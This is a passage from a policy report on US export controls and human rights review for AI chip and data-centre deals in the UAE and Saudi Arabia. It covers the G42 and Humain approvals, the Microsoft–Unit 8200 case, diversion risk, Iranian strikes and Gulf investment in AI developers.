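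For AI chips, the test therefore applies only to government buyers that need a licence. BIS could refuse a shipment of servers to the Saudi interior ministry on human rights grounds, because shipments to Saudi Arabia need a licence. It does not review sales of the same servers to the Emirati interior ministry, because the July 2026 rule lets government agencies there receive them without a licence. It does not review ordinary chatbot accounts either.

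Under the EAR's separate policy for AI chips, review depends mostly on the destination. As of June 2026, officials reviewing firearms and military goods under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regional stability* had to consider "promoting the observance of human rights throughout the world", but the section's paragraphs on chips had no equivalent wording. Officials could still apply the general test from the crime control section, but nothing in the chip policy would prompt them to.

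#### A stricter test that BIS barely used

The Biden administration wrote much clearer human rights conditions for data centres. In October 2024 BIS created a programme to approve trusted operators in advance. Operators had to report to BIS twice a year. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) cites a list of current customers as an example of what a report might contain. Such a list could have shown BIS that a police force had started renting capacity.

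The diffusion rule of January 2025 added guidelines for these operators. An applicant needs a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so. It must also ensure that nobody uses its equipment for activities that enable repression, including censorship and "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". These conditions were still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* in August 2026, more than a year after BIS told its staff to ignore the diffusion rule.

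In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that BIS's announcement could not formally take effect until Congress had received it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected this to change little in practice, because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything. Emirati operators now have an easier route through the July 2026 approval list, which has no human rights condition.

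#### Visible effects

BIS does not appear to have publicly refused or limited an AI chip sale to a friendly government because of human rights concerns. It does not normally publish individual licence decisions, so the human rights test may have influenced some of them without outsiders knowing.

BIS has openly cited human rights abuses as grounds for restricting particular organisations. The Entity List, one of its blacklists, restricts what American suppliers may sell to the organisations on it, including chips. BIS has listed many Chinese government bodies and companies for abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities, or for helping to commit them. It has also listed companies that helped governments target journalists and opposition politicians. BIS could list an abusive police force in a friendly country in the same way, but this would do much more diplomatic damage.

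Campaigners have suggested a more routine approach, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). Licensing officers would look harder at exports to countries that Freedom House or similar groups rate "partly free" or "not free". They would also have a list of uncontrolled products that governments use to abuse human rights. This approach would still miss chip buyers that need no licence, such as Emirati government agencies.

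### What suppliers have published

No developer or partner appears to have published a full human rights assessment of a sale to the Emirati or Saudi government. Google came closest, with a cloud region it planned in Saudi Arabia. In 2021 Access Now, Human Rights Watch and other groups asked Google to halt the project until it could show how it would reduce the risks. Google replied that the project had undergone an independent human rights assessment and that it had acted on the findings, but it did not publish the assessment or publicly describe what it had done.

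More recently, on 5 May 2026, Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the human rights risks of military use. OpenAI answered a week later. Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published the correspondence, according to Amnesty International's *Global* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) described its usage policies, the training meant to stop its models from assisting serious abuses, and its contract with the US Department of War. The contract sets limits much like those in the principles OpenAI published in July, and OpenAI staff embedded with the department are supposed to help spot problems. These are real safeguards, and the embedded staff go further than most suppliers' promises. But the letter doesn't mention a human rights assessment of any government customer. It refers repeatedly to "democratic governments", which doesn't answer Amnesty about OpenAI's work for non-democratic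 ones.

OpenAI had been less forthcoming a year earlier. In April 2025, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre invited the company to answer allegations about its role in the war in Gaza. The Centre received no reply, which it recorded in *OpenAI did not respond to the allegations*.

In the Gulf, campaigners have mostly asked for any due diligence at all. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights warned that investment in Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, would further restrict online debate and human rights work unless due diligence produced clear safeguards. It is partly concerned that the language model Humain is building could influence what people learn about current events or help someone run a smear campaign. A check limited to police surveillance would miss those uses.

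*AI must not ignore human rights*, a 2025 opinion article in The Jakarta Post, argues that large companies in other industries already know they must assess human rights effects before deploying a new system, while most AI companies have not even acknowledged this responsibility. The second claim does not fit OpenAI, which has written human rights into its rules, but outsiders cannot see how the company applies those rules. Cole's *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (2026) found a similar gap between policy and practice across American companies.

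Suppliers have some good reasons to keep a full assessment secret, since publishing it might reveal how an agency protects its systems or put a local source in danger. A supplier could still publish a page that names the agency, describes the permitted tasks, lists the warning signs it found and explains how it responded. The food import pilot in Abu Dhabi would be an easy place to start because food import permits involve little that either side needs to keep secret.

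### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from a military customer after journalists reported how the customer was using them. The case is unusually well documented. The customer's country holds competitive elections, so a rule based only on regime type would probably not have prevented the sale.

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's products. On 6 August, *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported in a joint investigation that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored millions of ordinary phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, the military intercepted the calls with its own equipment, kept them in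 a separate area of Azure, and used AI to analyse the audio.

Microsoft also faced pressure from its own staff. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance* reported that a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests over the company's role in the war.

On 15 August Microsoft announced a review of whether the unit had broken its standard terms, which already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft could not look at the stored files because of its promises to customers, so its investigators went through the company's own accounts, emails and internal documents instead.

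Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the results to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The company had found evidence that supported "elements" of *The Guardian*'s account, including details of the defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Some coverage went further than Smith did. SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit*, for example, said the review had confirmed mass surveillance, although the reviewers never opened the files.

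Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but did not end its relationship with the defence ministry. Smith told staff that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region would continue. This follows the logic of the State Department's guidance, since Microsoft removed the services connected to the reported abuse and kept those that protect networks from attack. Its review was still open at that point.

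The guidance supports faster action than Microsoft took. It recommends disabling a product while the supplier investigates a credible and serious complaint, but Microsoft announced its decision 50 days after the investigation was published. *The Guardian*'s reporting, reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, suggests that Unit 8200 moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of publication. An immediate suspension might have prevented this, but it would also have cut off a military customer in wartime based on a newspaper report.

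Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian*'s sources had information Microsoft could not reach without breaking its privacy commitments. Other cloud companies reasonably make similar promises, since a hospital does not want its supplier reading patients' files. But Microsoft found useful evidence in ordinary business records once it looked. A supplier could regularly check such records on its security customers and ask questions when an agency's storage grows far beyond what its stated purpose needs.

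Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that Unit 8200 planned to transfer the calls to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. If the transfer went ahead, Microsoft's decision changed which company stored the calls but did not stop the surveillance.

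## Setting the terms of a data-centre deal in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

A reviewer can approve a sale on conditions when the buyer seems too risky to approve outright but not bad enough to refuse. The US government did this in November 2025 for two Gulf companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Most of the known conditions are meant to keep chips and model weights from reaching China. They do less to control how the host government uses a data centre, and they cannot protect it from missile attack.

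### G42's break with China

In 2023 G42 looked like a poor candidate for American chips because it had done business with Chinese companies and used Chinese telecommunications equipment. US officials feared that American technology would reach Beijing through the company.

The CIA sent an experienced officer, Jonny Gannon, to find out whether G42 could be trusted, according to a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in the Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. Working under diplomatic cover at the US embassy in Abu Dhabi, Gannon examined the company's leadership, partners and security practices. He also looked into its chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its past links with Chinese technology and surveillance businesses.

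A check on who owned G42 would have missed most of this, and few sellers could investigate a company's equipment and business partners as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can.

Emirati officials then began using Gannon to learn what the US government wanted before it would let G42 have sensitive technology. This probably made the changes at G42 faster and more precise. It also weakens the assessment as evidence, because Gannon had helped G42 try to meet the US conditions and so had a reason to conclude that it had met them.

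G42 replaced Chinese technology, reduced its exposure to China and accepted extra security requirements. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that it had also sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. Outsiders can check the equipment most easily, because an inspector can identify the manufacturer. A share sale is harder to judge without knowing the buyer, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs G42, also oversees a large network of other investments. A sale to one of them would have left the Chinese shares under his influence.

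Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The deal included a binding security framework, on which the companies consulted the US and UAE governments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. A contract like this can cover a company's general conduct as well as its use of one shipment, which makes it broader than an export licence. A board seat also gives the supplier early news of a change in strategy. But because Microsoft was both supervising G42 and investing in it, it could not punish a serious breach without damaging its own investment.

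Some members of Congress and security officials still opposed the arrangement, because advanced chips have military and intelligence uses. Supporters answered that shutting the UAE out would push it towards Beijing. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers to get American ones, which is some evidence for the supporters' view, but it doesn't show that the company would make the same choice if Chinese chips were as good.

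### The May 2025 framework

The United States and the UAE announced a technology agreement, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Its centrepiece is a five-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus and several American companies will help operate it. The UAE promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion". The two governments also agreed to cooperate on "know your customer" checks, which establish who is renting the computing power.

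The department describes the compute as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The clause specifies who may sell the computing power but not who may use it. Microsoft could rent its share to an Emirati ministry, a Kenyan bank or an Indian start-up, and the department advertises the site as a way to reach nearly half the world's population. The announcement also does not specify who approves the other cloud providers or on what grounds.

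In return for American chips, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The promise about China is hard to verify without a definition of "AI tie", which might cover a joint laboratory with Huawei but not a phone network that runs on Huawei's equipment.

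### Stargate UAE

The campus begins with Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says that G42 will build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are the other partners.

It is less clear who will own the chips. The November 2025 approval allowed G42 to buy them, which suggests that it will own at least some. Ownership matters most when the partnership ends. OpenAI and Oracle can see and control the work while they run the servers, but if they leave, the owner of the chips can bring in another operator.

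The Emirati state will probably be a large user of the finished cluster. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said it could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. Taken literally, that includes the police and intelligence services.

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that G42 had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts by early December 2026. They were not yet in service. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the site as entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before customers arrive. Khazna, the G42 company that built them, was also preparing for the next phase. OpenAI's permit pilot for Abu Dhabi, which began in November, presumably runs in older data centres elsewhere in the country.

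The remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE and the other four gigawatts of the campus are still only planned. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That would give the UAE more leverage, because few American tenants could quickly find as much electricity elsewhere in the region.

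### Humain and its suppliers

Humain is younger than G42, so it has a shorter record to check. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, backs it. In November 2026 the state oil company, Aramco, bought a 49 percent stake, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Humain remains a sovereign customer, since the Saudi state controls both shareholders. But a careful supplier would repeat its ownership search, because a new shareholder of that size can bring its own directors, contractors and foreign partners.

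Humain announced most of its large deals in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* describes the plans with Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and Qualcomm. Humain announced plans with xAI and Amazon at about the same time.

| American company | What Humain announced |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Buying 600,000 AI chips for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States |
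| AMD and Cisco | A joint venture to build up to one gigawatt by 2030 |
| xAI | A 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia |
| Amazon | Up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh, which Amazon would supply and manage |
| Qualcomm, with the software company Adobe | Arabic content made with Allam, Humain's language model |

AMD's MI355X chips are now running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. If Humain sells computing power abroad, someone has to check its foreign customers as well as Humain itself. In October 2026 Humain added an 84-megawatt plan with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an American customer it has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

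Exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia after a deal is announced, even when the buyer is an American company such as Amazon. The latest approval that the Commerce Department has announced for Humain appears to date from November 2025.

### The approvals of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which were then among Nvidia's most powerful chips. Because the limit is set in equivalents, a buyer can choose other products, such as AMD's, but the number it may buy depends on how BIS converts those chips into GB300s. The department did not publish a conversion table.

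Very little is public about the conditions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It adds that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and will monitor compliance. The present tense suggests officials were still settling some details when they announced the decision. The department has not explained how often the companies must report, whether American inspectors may enter the buildings, whether the chips must stay at a named site, or what happens after a breach.

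A January 2026 memo by Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, recommends publishing the requirements. Soliman argues mainly that chip makers and data-centre operators would invest more if they knew the standard for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks. Publication would also let outsiders judge whether G42 and Humain had kept their commitments. The department could reasonably keep guard rotas and network designs secret, but publishing a reporting schedule or a list of penalties would do little to help a thief.

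Soliman also wants a fixed timetable between approval and delivery, because chips lose value quickly during paperwork delays. That would help an honest buyer, but BIS has the most influence before delivery, and a short deadline would leave it less time to find a problem.

The two companies' positions have since diverged. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that G42 is now temporarily exempt from needing licences. Licence conditions normally apply to the chips shipped under that licence, so G42 may be able to receive later chips free of the November conditions, unless it accepted those conditions for its whole business or signed a separate agreement.

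#### How much of the campus 35,000 chips would fill

Soliman estimates that one gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 chips. If the gigawatt covers the whole site, including cooling and networking, each chip accounts for 2 kilowatts:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 500,000 chips = 2 kW per chip

35,000 chips × 2 kW = 70,000 kW, or 70 MW

The result depends on cooling efficiency, which is uncertain in a desert. The table shows how much the result changes if the true efficiency is somewhat lower or higher.

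| Power per chip | 35,000 chips draw | Share of the 200 MW first phase | Share of the 1 GW plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kW | 52.5 MW | 26% | 5% |
| 2 kW | 70 MW | 35% | 7% |
| 2.5 kW | 87.5 MW | 44% | 9% |

On any of these assumptions, G42's approval would fill less than half of the two finished buildings. The first phase needs about 100,000 chips if each draws 2 kilowatts. The chips not covered by the approval would have to come from American partners or from G42's purchases under its exemption. The November conditions, whatever they are, may therefore apply to only a small part of the finished cluster.

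Humain's approval is also small compared with its plans. It covers 35,000 chips, about 6 percent of the 600,000 Nvidia chips that Humain wants, although chips for the company's American data centres need no export licence. The 84-megawatt plan of October 2026 would use about 42,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, more than the approval covers. If that site is in Saudi Arabia and uses similar chips, Humain or its American customer will probably need a further approval.

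### What each condition can prevent

A reviewer can choose from several kinds of condition that address different risks. The table shows what the parties have said publicly about each one in the two countries. A blank means no public terms are known.

| Condition | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| American operator | OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE | Amazon, for the chips it plans to supply |
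| Reserved capacity | For US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | |
| Customer screening | A joint promise to improve checks | |
| Inspection | BIS monitors G42, by unpublished methods | BIS monitors Humain, by unpublished methods |
| Chip tracking | | |
| Limits on storing weights | OpenAI reviews each new model before deploying it | |
| Matching investment | G42 promises to match its building in the United States | Humain plans data centres in the United States |

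#### American operators and reserved capacity

An American operator is the best protection against secret misuse. Its staff can see which customers are running work, it can close an account the same day, and it risks prosecution in the United States if it knowingly serves a forbidden customer. To rent chips secretly to a Chinese company, the host would have to deceive the operator or recruit someone inside it.

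An American company can be called the operator of a data centre without having much control over it. G42 might employ the technicians, hold the keys to the building and manage the electricity, while the American company handles only the software. A reviewer should ask who holds the administrator passwords, who can enter the server rooms, and whether the American company can shut the system down without local help. Even an operator with all of these controls can't stop a government from sending soldiers to take over the site.

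Reserving capacity for American cloud companies works in a similar way. It makes Microsoft or Oracle responsible for choosing customers, instead of a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. It does not prevent the American company from choosing to serve a customer such as an interior ministry.

#### Customer screening

Screening covers customers who never physically handle the chips, such as a Chinese company that rents time on a cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Trump administration wrote its November 2026 rule mainly to stop this kind of indirect access, according to Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

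A good check starts with the customer's owners and the source of its money, and continues after the customer signs up. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, whereas a company answering its own customers' questions needs fewer chips and uses them more during the day. If a small trading firm runs a month-long job on 5,000 chips, the operator has good reason to ask who the firm is working for. Resellers weaken this check, as they do for Claude accounts.

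#### Inspection and chip tracking

Inspection can reveal whether chips have left the building. This is easier for a large site than it sounds. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so 35,000 chips would fill fewer than 500 racks. Inspectors could count the racks in a day, though they would also need to check serial numbers in case someone had swapped in older chips. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, checking 300 at random would reveal at least one gap about 95 percent of the time:

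1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose which chips to check and that the operator can't move hardware before they arrive. An inspection would be much less useful if G42 could schedule it weeks in advance. Accounting for every chip also wouldn't show what the chips had been used to compute.

Tracking chips could fill the gaps between inspections. In one method, a server at a known location sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer correctly. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than about 500 kilometres away. China is over 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a chip moved there would reply too late to a server in the UAE, and a disconnected chip wouldn't reply at all. Like inspections, this method can't detect remote users.

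Nvidia cannot yet offer a system that monitors both a chip and its user. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that "knowing the end users is a very complicated problem" and that the company has no system for it, according to Stephen N R, in *American chips, Iranian strikes*. Huang has a commercial reason to make the problem sound hard, because Nvidia would have to meet any tracking requirement. Still, his admission means a Gulf deal cannot simply leave monitoring to Nvidia.

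#### Limits on model weights

A developer cannot recall stolen weights, so it may run only older or smaller models at a foreign site. The host then gets a worse service, which may defeat the purpose of the deal.

The developer can also send the weights encrypted and keep the key elsewhere. In a typical design, a chip proves to a remote server that it is genuine and running approved software. The server then sends the key into a protected part of the chip, where the weights are decrypted for use. If someone seized the building and restarted the machines, the developer could refuse to send the key again. This arrangement protects well against a stolen disk, but it is less certain to withstand a state with physical possession of the chips, skilled engineers and plenty of time.

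In the 2025 security paper for its country programme, OpenAI commits to this general approach. It promises "hardware-backed security", strong encryption, and a "zero-trust" design, in which the system checks every request, even those from inside the network. The paper also covers insider threats and tampering with equipment before delivery. Apart from the promised review of each new model, it sets no limit on which weights OpenAI may store abroad and does not explain what would make a country's environment unsuitable. OpenAI may want to avoid a fixed rule because it promises to keep updating its protections, but without one, a host government could press for the newest model each time.

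#### Matching investment

G42's Peng Xiao promised in November 2025 that G42 would "continue to match in the US" what it builds in the UAE. OpenAI's partner countries make a similar commitment, and one of the three principles in OpenAI's security paper is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

This condition addresses the fear that compute will move abroad. It doesn't directly prevent diversion, since a company could match every dollar and still rent its Gulf chips to anyone. It may help indirectly, because the US government could freeze or seize American assets if the buyer broke its promises. Whether the condition preserves the balance of compute depends on what "match" means. A dollar spent on land in Texas adds less computing power than a dollar spent on chips in Abu Dhabi, and G42 has not published a way of measuring the match.

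### Whether chips have leaked from the Gulf

There appears to be no publicly documented case of AI chips passing from a Gulf data centre to China. The best-documented routes run elsewhere in Asia. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research non-profit C4ADS, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutions also bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, mostly as part of larger contracts with obscure suppliers.

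This is limited evidence about the Gulf. Kondi used Chinese government records, company data and trade data from Southeast Asia, and the trade data would not normally show a shipment from Dubai to Shenzhen. The report also counts only chips that the documents name explicitly, so Kondi thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher.

The largest case in the report is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than 300 times the value of the 50 shipments. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, reported that the Commerce Department added the company and six affiliates to its Entity List in November 2026 because it suspected them of diverting chips to China. If those suspicions are right, reviewers should worry less about small traders than about big customers whose purchases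 look normal. A Gulf campus is much closer to such a customer than to a small trader.

Unlike Megaspeed, G42 was studied by American intelligence officers before the largest approvals. *The Wall Street Journal*'s account suggests their work eased suspicions about the company. This is some evidence against diversion, but the public has only the newspaper's description of the findings, and the investigation began before most of the chips arrived.

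The evidence on the other side mainly concerns the opportunity for diversion rather than diversion itself. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centres or supplied networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, and much of this equipment is still in use, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Where Chinese and American data centres are close together, local engineers, contractors and telecom companies may work for both, which makes it easier to copy a design or arrange a hidden connection.

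Gulf governments also have their own reasons to keep American chips away from some Chinese companies. Stephen N R describes a CNBC report that a Chinese satellite company, Chang Guang, used Nvidia chips to train a system to analyse satellite images. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had reportedly bought control of a satellite from the company's network, and the *Financial Times* linked that satellite to surveillance of American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. China denied the *Financial Times* report, and CNBC could not establish whether anyone used the Nvidia-trained system on the satellite's images. Nothing suggests that the chips came through the Gulf, but the case shows how technology that reached China could help someone attack the Gulf.

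Large-scale diversion from the Gulf is unproven, and perhaps unlikely at the most closely watched sites. That doesn't justify dropping inspections, which cost very little compared with a $30 billion cluster.

### Missiles and the campus

Every condition so far addresses dangers from the buyer or its customers, but another government can also attack the data centres, as Iran did in 2026. After war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

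In March Iran's Revolutionary Guards also listed Middle Eastern sites linked to 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). The companies included Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco, the last two of which are partners in Stargate UAE. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the Stargate UAE cluster and showed a map of its supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted.

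An American partner makes a data centre's chips less likely to be diverted, but may make the site a more attractive target for Iran. The more openly a site belongs to the American AI industry, the more an attack on it would hurt the United States. A site with Chinese tenants might be safer from Iranian missiles, but it would fail the checks it must pass to get the chips.

#### The reported plan to spread out

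Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans for the five-gigawatt campus. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. Officials were considering several protections:

- placing some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains
- adding drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment
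- using blast-resistant concrete
- installing backup power and cooling

The first phase would go ahead with some changes. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or what it would cost. G42 neither confirmed nor denied the report, replying that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review.

Spreading computing capacity across many sites would limit the damage from any one strike. If Iran destroyed one of ten equal sites, the network would lose a tenth of its capacity instead of most of it. This would help less if all ten depended on the same power lines or undersea cables, since an attacker could aim at those.

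Spreading the chips over ten mountain sites would also make the conditions on the sale harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to get into ten sites and check ten sets of serial numbers, and chips would move between sites for ordinary reasons, which would make theft harder to detect. The mountains are mostly in the northern and eastern emirates, so different local authorities might be involved. A military data centre inside a mountain would be the hardest place for an American inspector to visit, and under the July 2026 rule the armed forces do not need a licence for their chips anyway.

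After an attack on a data centre, an operator might report 2,000 chips as destroyed when it had lost only 1,500, and sell the other 500. The contract should require the operator to keep damaged hardware for inspection and to account for each serial number, even in wartime. It should also specify who may enter a damaged building and what happens to any model weights stored there, because the site may be without guards or locked doors for days.

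The developer's remaining protection is to avoid depending on the site. With customers' permission, it can keep copies of their data in another country, along with enough spare capacity elsewhere to keep essential services running. This is harder when governments insist on keeping their data in the country. A health ministry whose records exist only in Abu Dhabi could lose both its AI service and its data in the same strike, however well the supplier had vetted the ministry.

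## Investment ties and political interests that bear on the decision

The people who approve a sale and negotiate its conditions may benefit from it. All suppliers want sales, but Gulf governments also own shares in American developers, and a member of the UAE's ruling family has reportedly bought a stake in a company linked to President Trump's family. Much of this is well documented, but there is far less evidence that these interests have changed any decision about AI.

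### Gulf money in the developers

The most important investor is MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that Mubadala and G42 founded. It holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *OpenAI正洽谈300亿美元融资事宜，估值1.4万亿美元* (2026). MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chairs G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser. A developer that turned down a G42 project, or a request from an Emirati intelligence service, might therefore disappoint the chairman of one of its shareholders.

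The table lists the main investments by Gulf state funds and state-backed companies. Any funding round size it gives is the total from all investors, because funds and developers seldom publish each investor's share.

| Investor | Developer | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Joined a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 |
| MGX | Anthropic | Helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026 |
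| MGX | xAI | Joined rounds of $6 billion in December 2024 and $20 billion in January 2026 |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Agreed in March 2024, through a subsidiary, to buy about $500 million of shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Joined a $13 billion round in September 2025 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | Joined the $20 billion round in January 2026 |
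| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | Invested $3 billion in February 2026 |

Other investors have put in more. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). But these companies also have an interest in Gulf sales. Nvidia supplies the chips, Amazon runs data centres in the region, and SoftBank is a partner in Stargate UAE. Microsoft and Nvidia also run a $30 billion infrastructure fund with MGX and the American investment firm BlackRock, according to 鞭牛士Bianews. When BIS asks companies like these to investigate an Emirati customer, they may be investigating a co-investor.

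### OpenAI's fundraising in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI was raising money from UAE funds in the same weeks that it was selling to Abu Dhabi's government. Stanciuc (2026) reported in early October, in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, that OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion. The UAE funds might together have supplied up to $10 billion of that. OpenAI had set a fixed price that valued the company at $1.4 trillion before the new investment, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资 多家基金或组建财团注资最高100亿美元* (2026).

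At that price, $10 billion would have bought the UAE funds a very small stake:

$10 billion ÷ ($1,400 billion + $30 billion) ≈ 0.7%

A shareholder with a 0.7 percent stake has few votes, so it has influence mainly because the developer hopes it will invest again. OpenAI will need a lot more money, because by July 2026 it had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres.

OpenAI signed its four Abu Dhabi agreements on 2 November. The next day, Lee (2026) noted in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion funding round. On 6 November, investors sent OpenAI $11 billion, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The valuation was about a tenth below what OpenAI had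 sought in October. The sources did not name the investors, so it is possible that none of the $11 billion came from the UAE.

The dates are on record, but nobody has shown that OpenAI offered the agreements in return for investment. It would probably have wanted them anyway, since a permit service for a rich government is good business. The risk is greater in a later decision. If the Emirati interior ministry asked for access while OpenAI was raising money in Abu Dhabi, everyone involved in the review would know that a refusal might jeopardize the investment. The same would be true if Mubadala asked, since it is both a customer of OpenAI and a founder of the fund that owns OpenAI shares.

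Investment can also restrain the investor. MGX would damage its own holdings if it pushed a developer into a scandal, and it doesn't depend on any one developer because it owns shares in three competitors. MGX therefore has a reason to care about the developers' reputations in the United States, but no obvious reason to care whether Emirati police use a model against a critic, unless the case becomes public.

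### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. But on 20 July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Kurko (2025) called the change an "ethical reversal" in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*.

Amodei conceded that the investment would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside", and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he argued that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business. He said the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure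 AI funding* contrasts this with his earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

The memo did set a limit. Anthropic wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", according to American Bazaar, and Amodei remained opposed to building large AI data centres in the region. A ruler could seize or use a data centre but would only gain money from owning shares. Amodei's January 2026 essay follows the same reasoning in warning that governments could expropriate data centres.

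Anthropic appears to have kept to the limit on data centres. It has not announced one of its own in the Gulf, and it is not among the eight American companies that BIS approved to receive chips in the UAE without a licence. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on that list and offer Claude through their clouds, so Claude could run in the Gulf without Anthropic building anything there.

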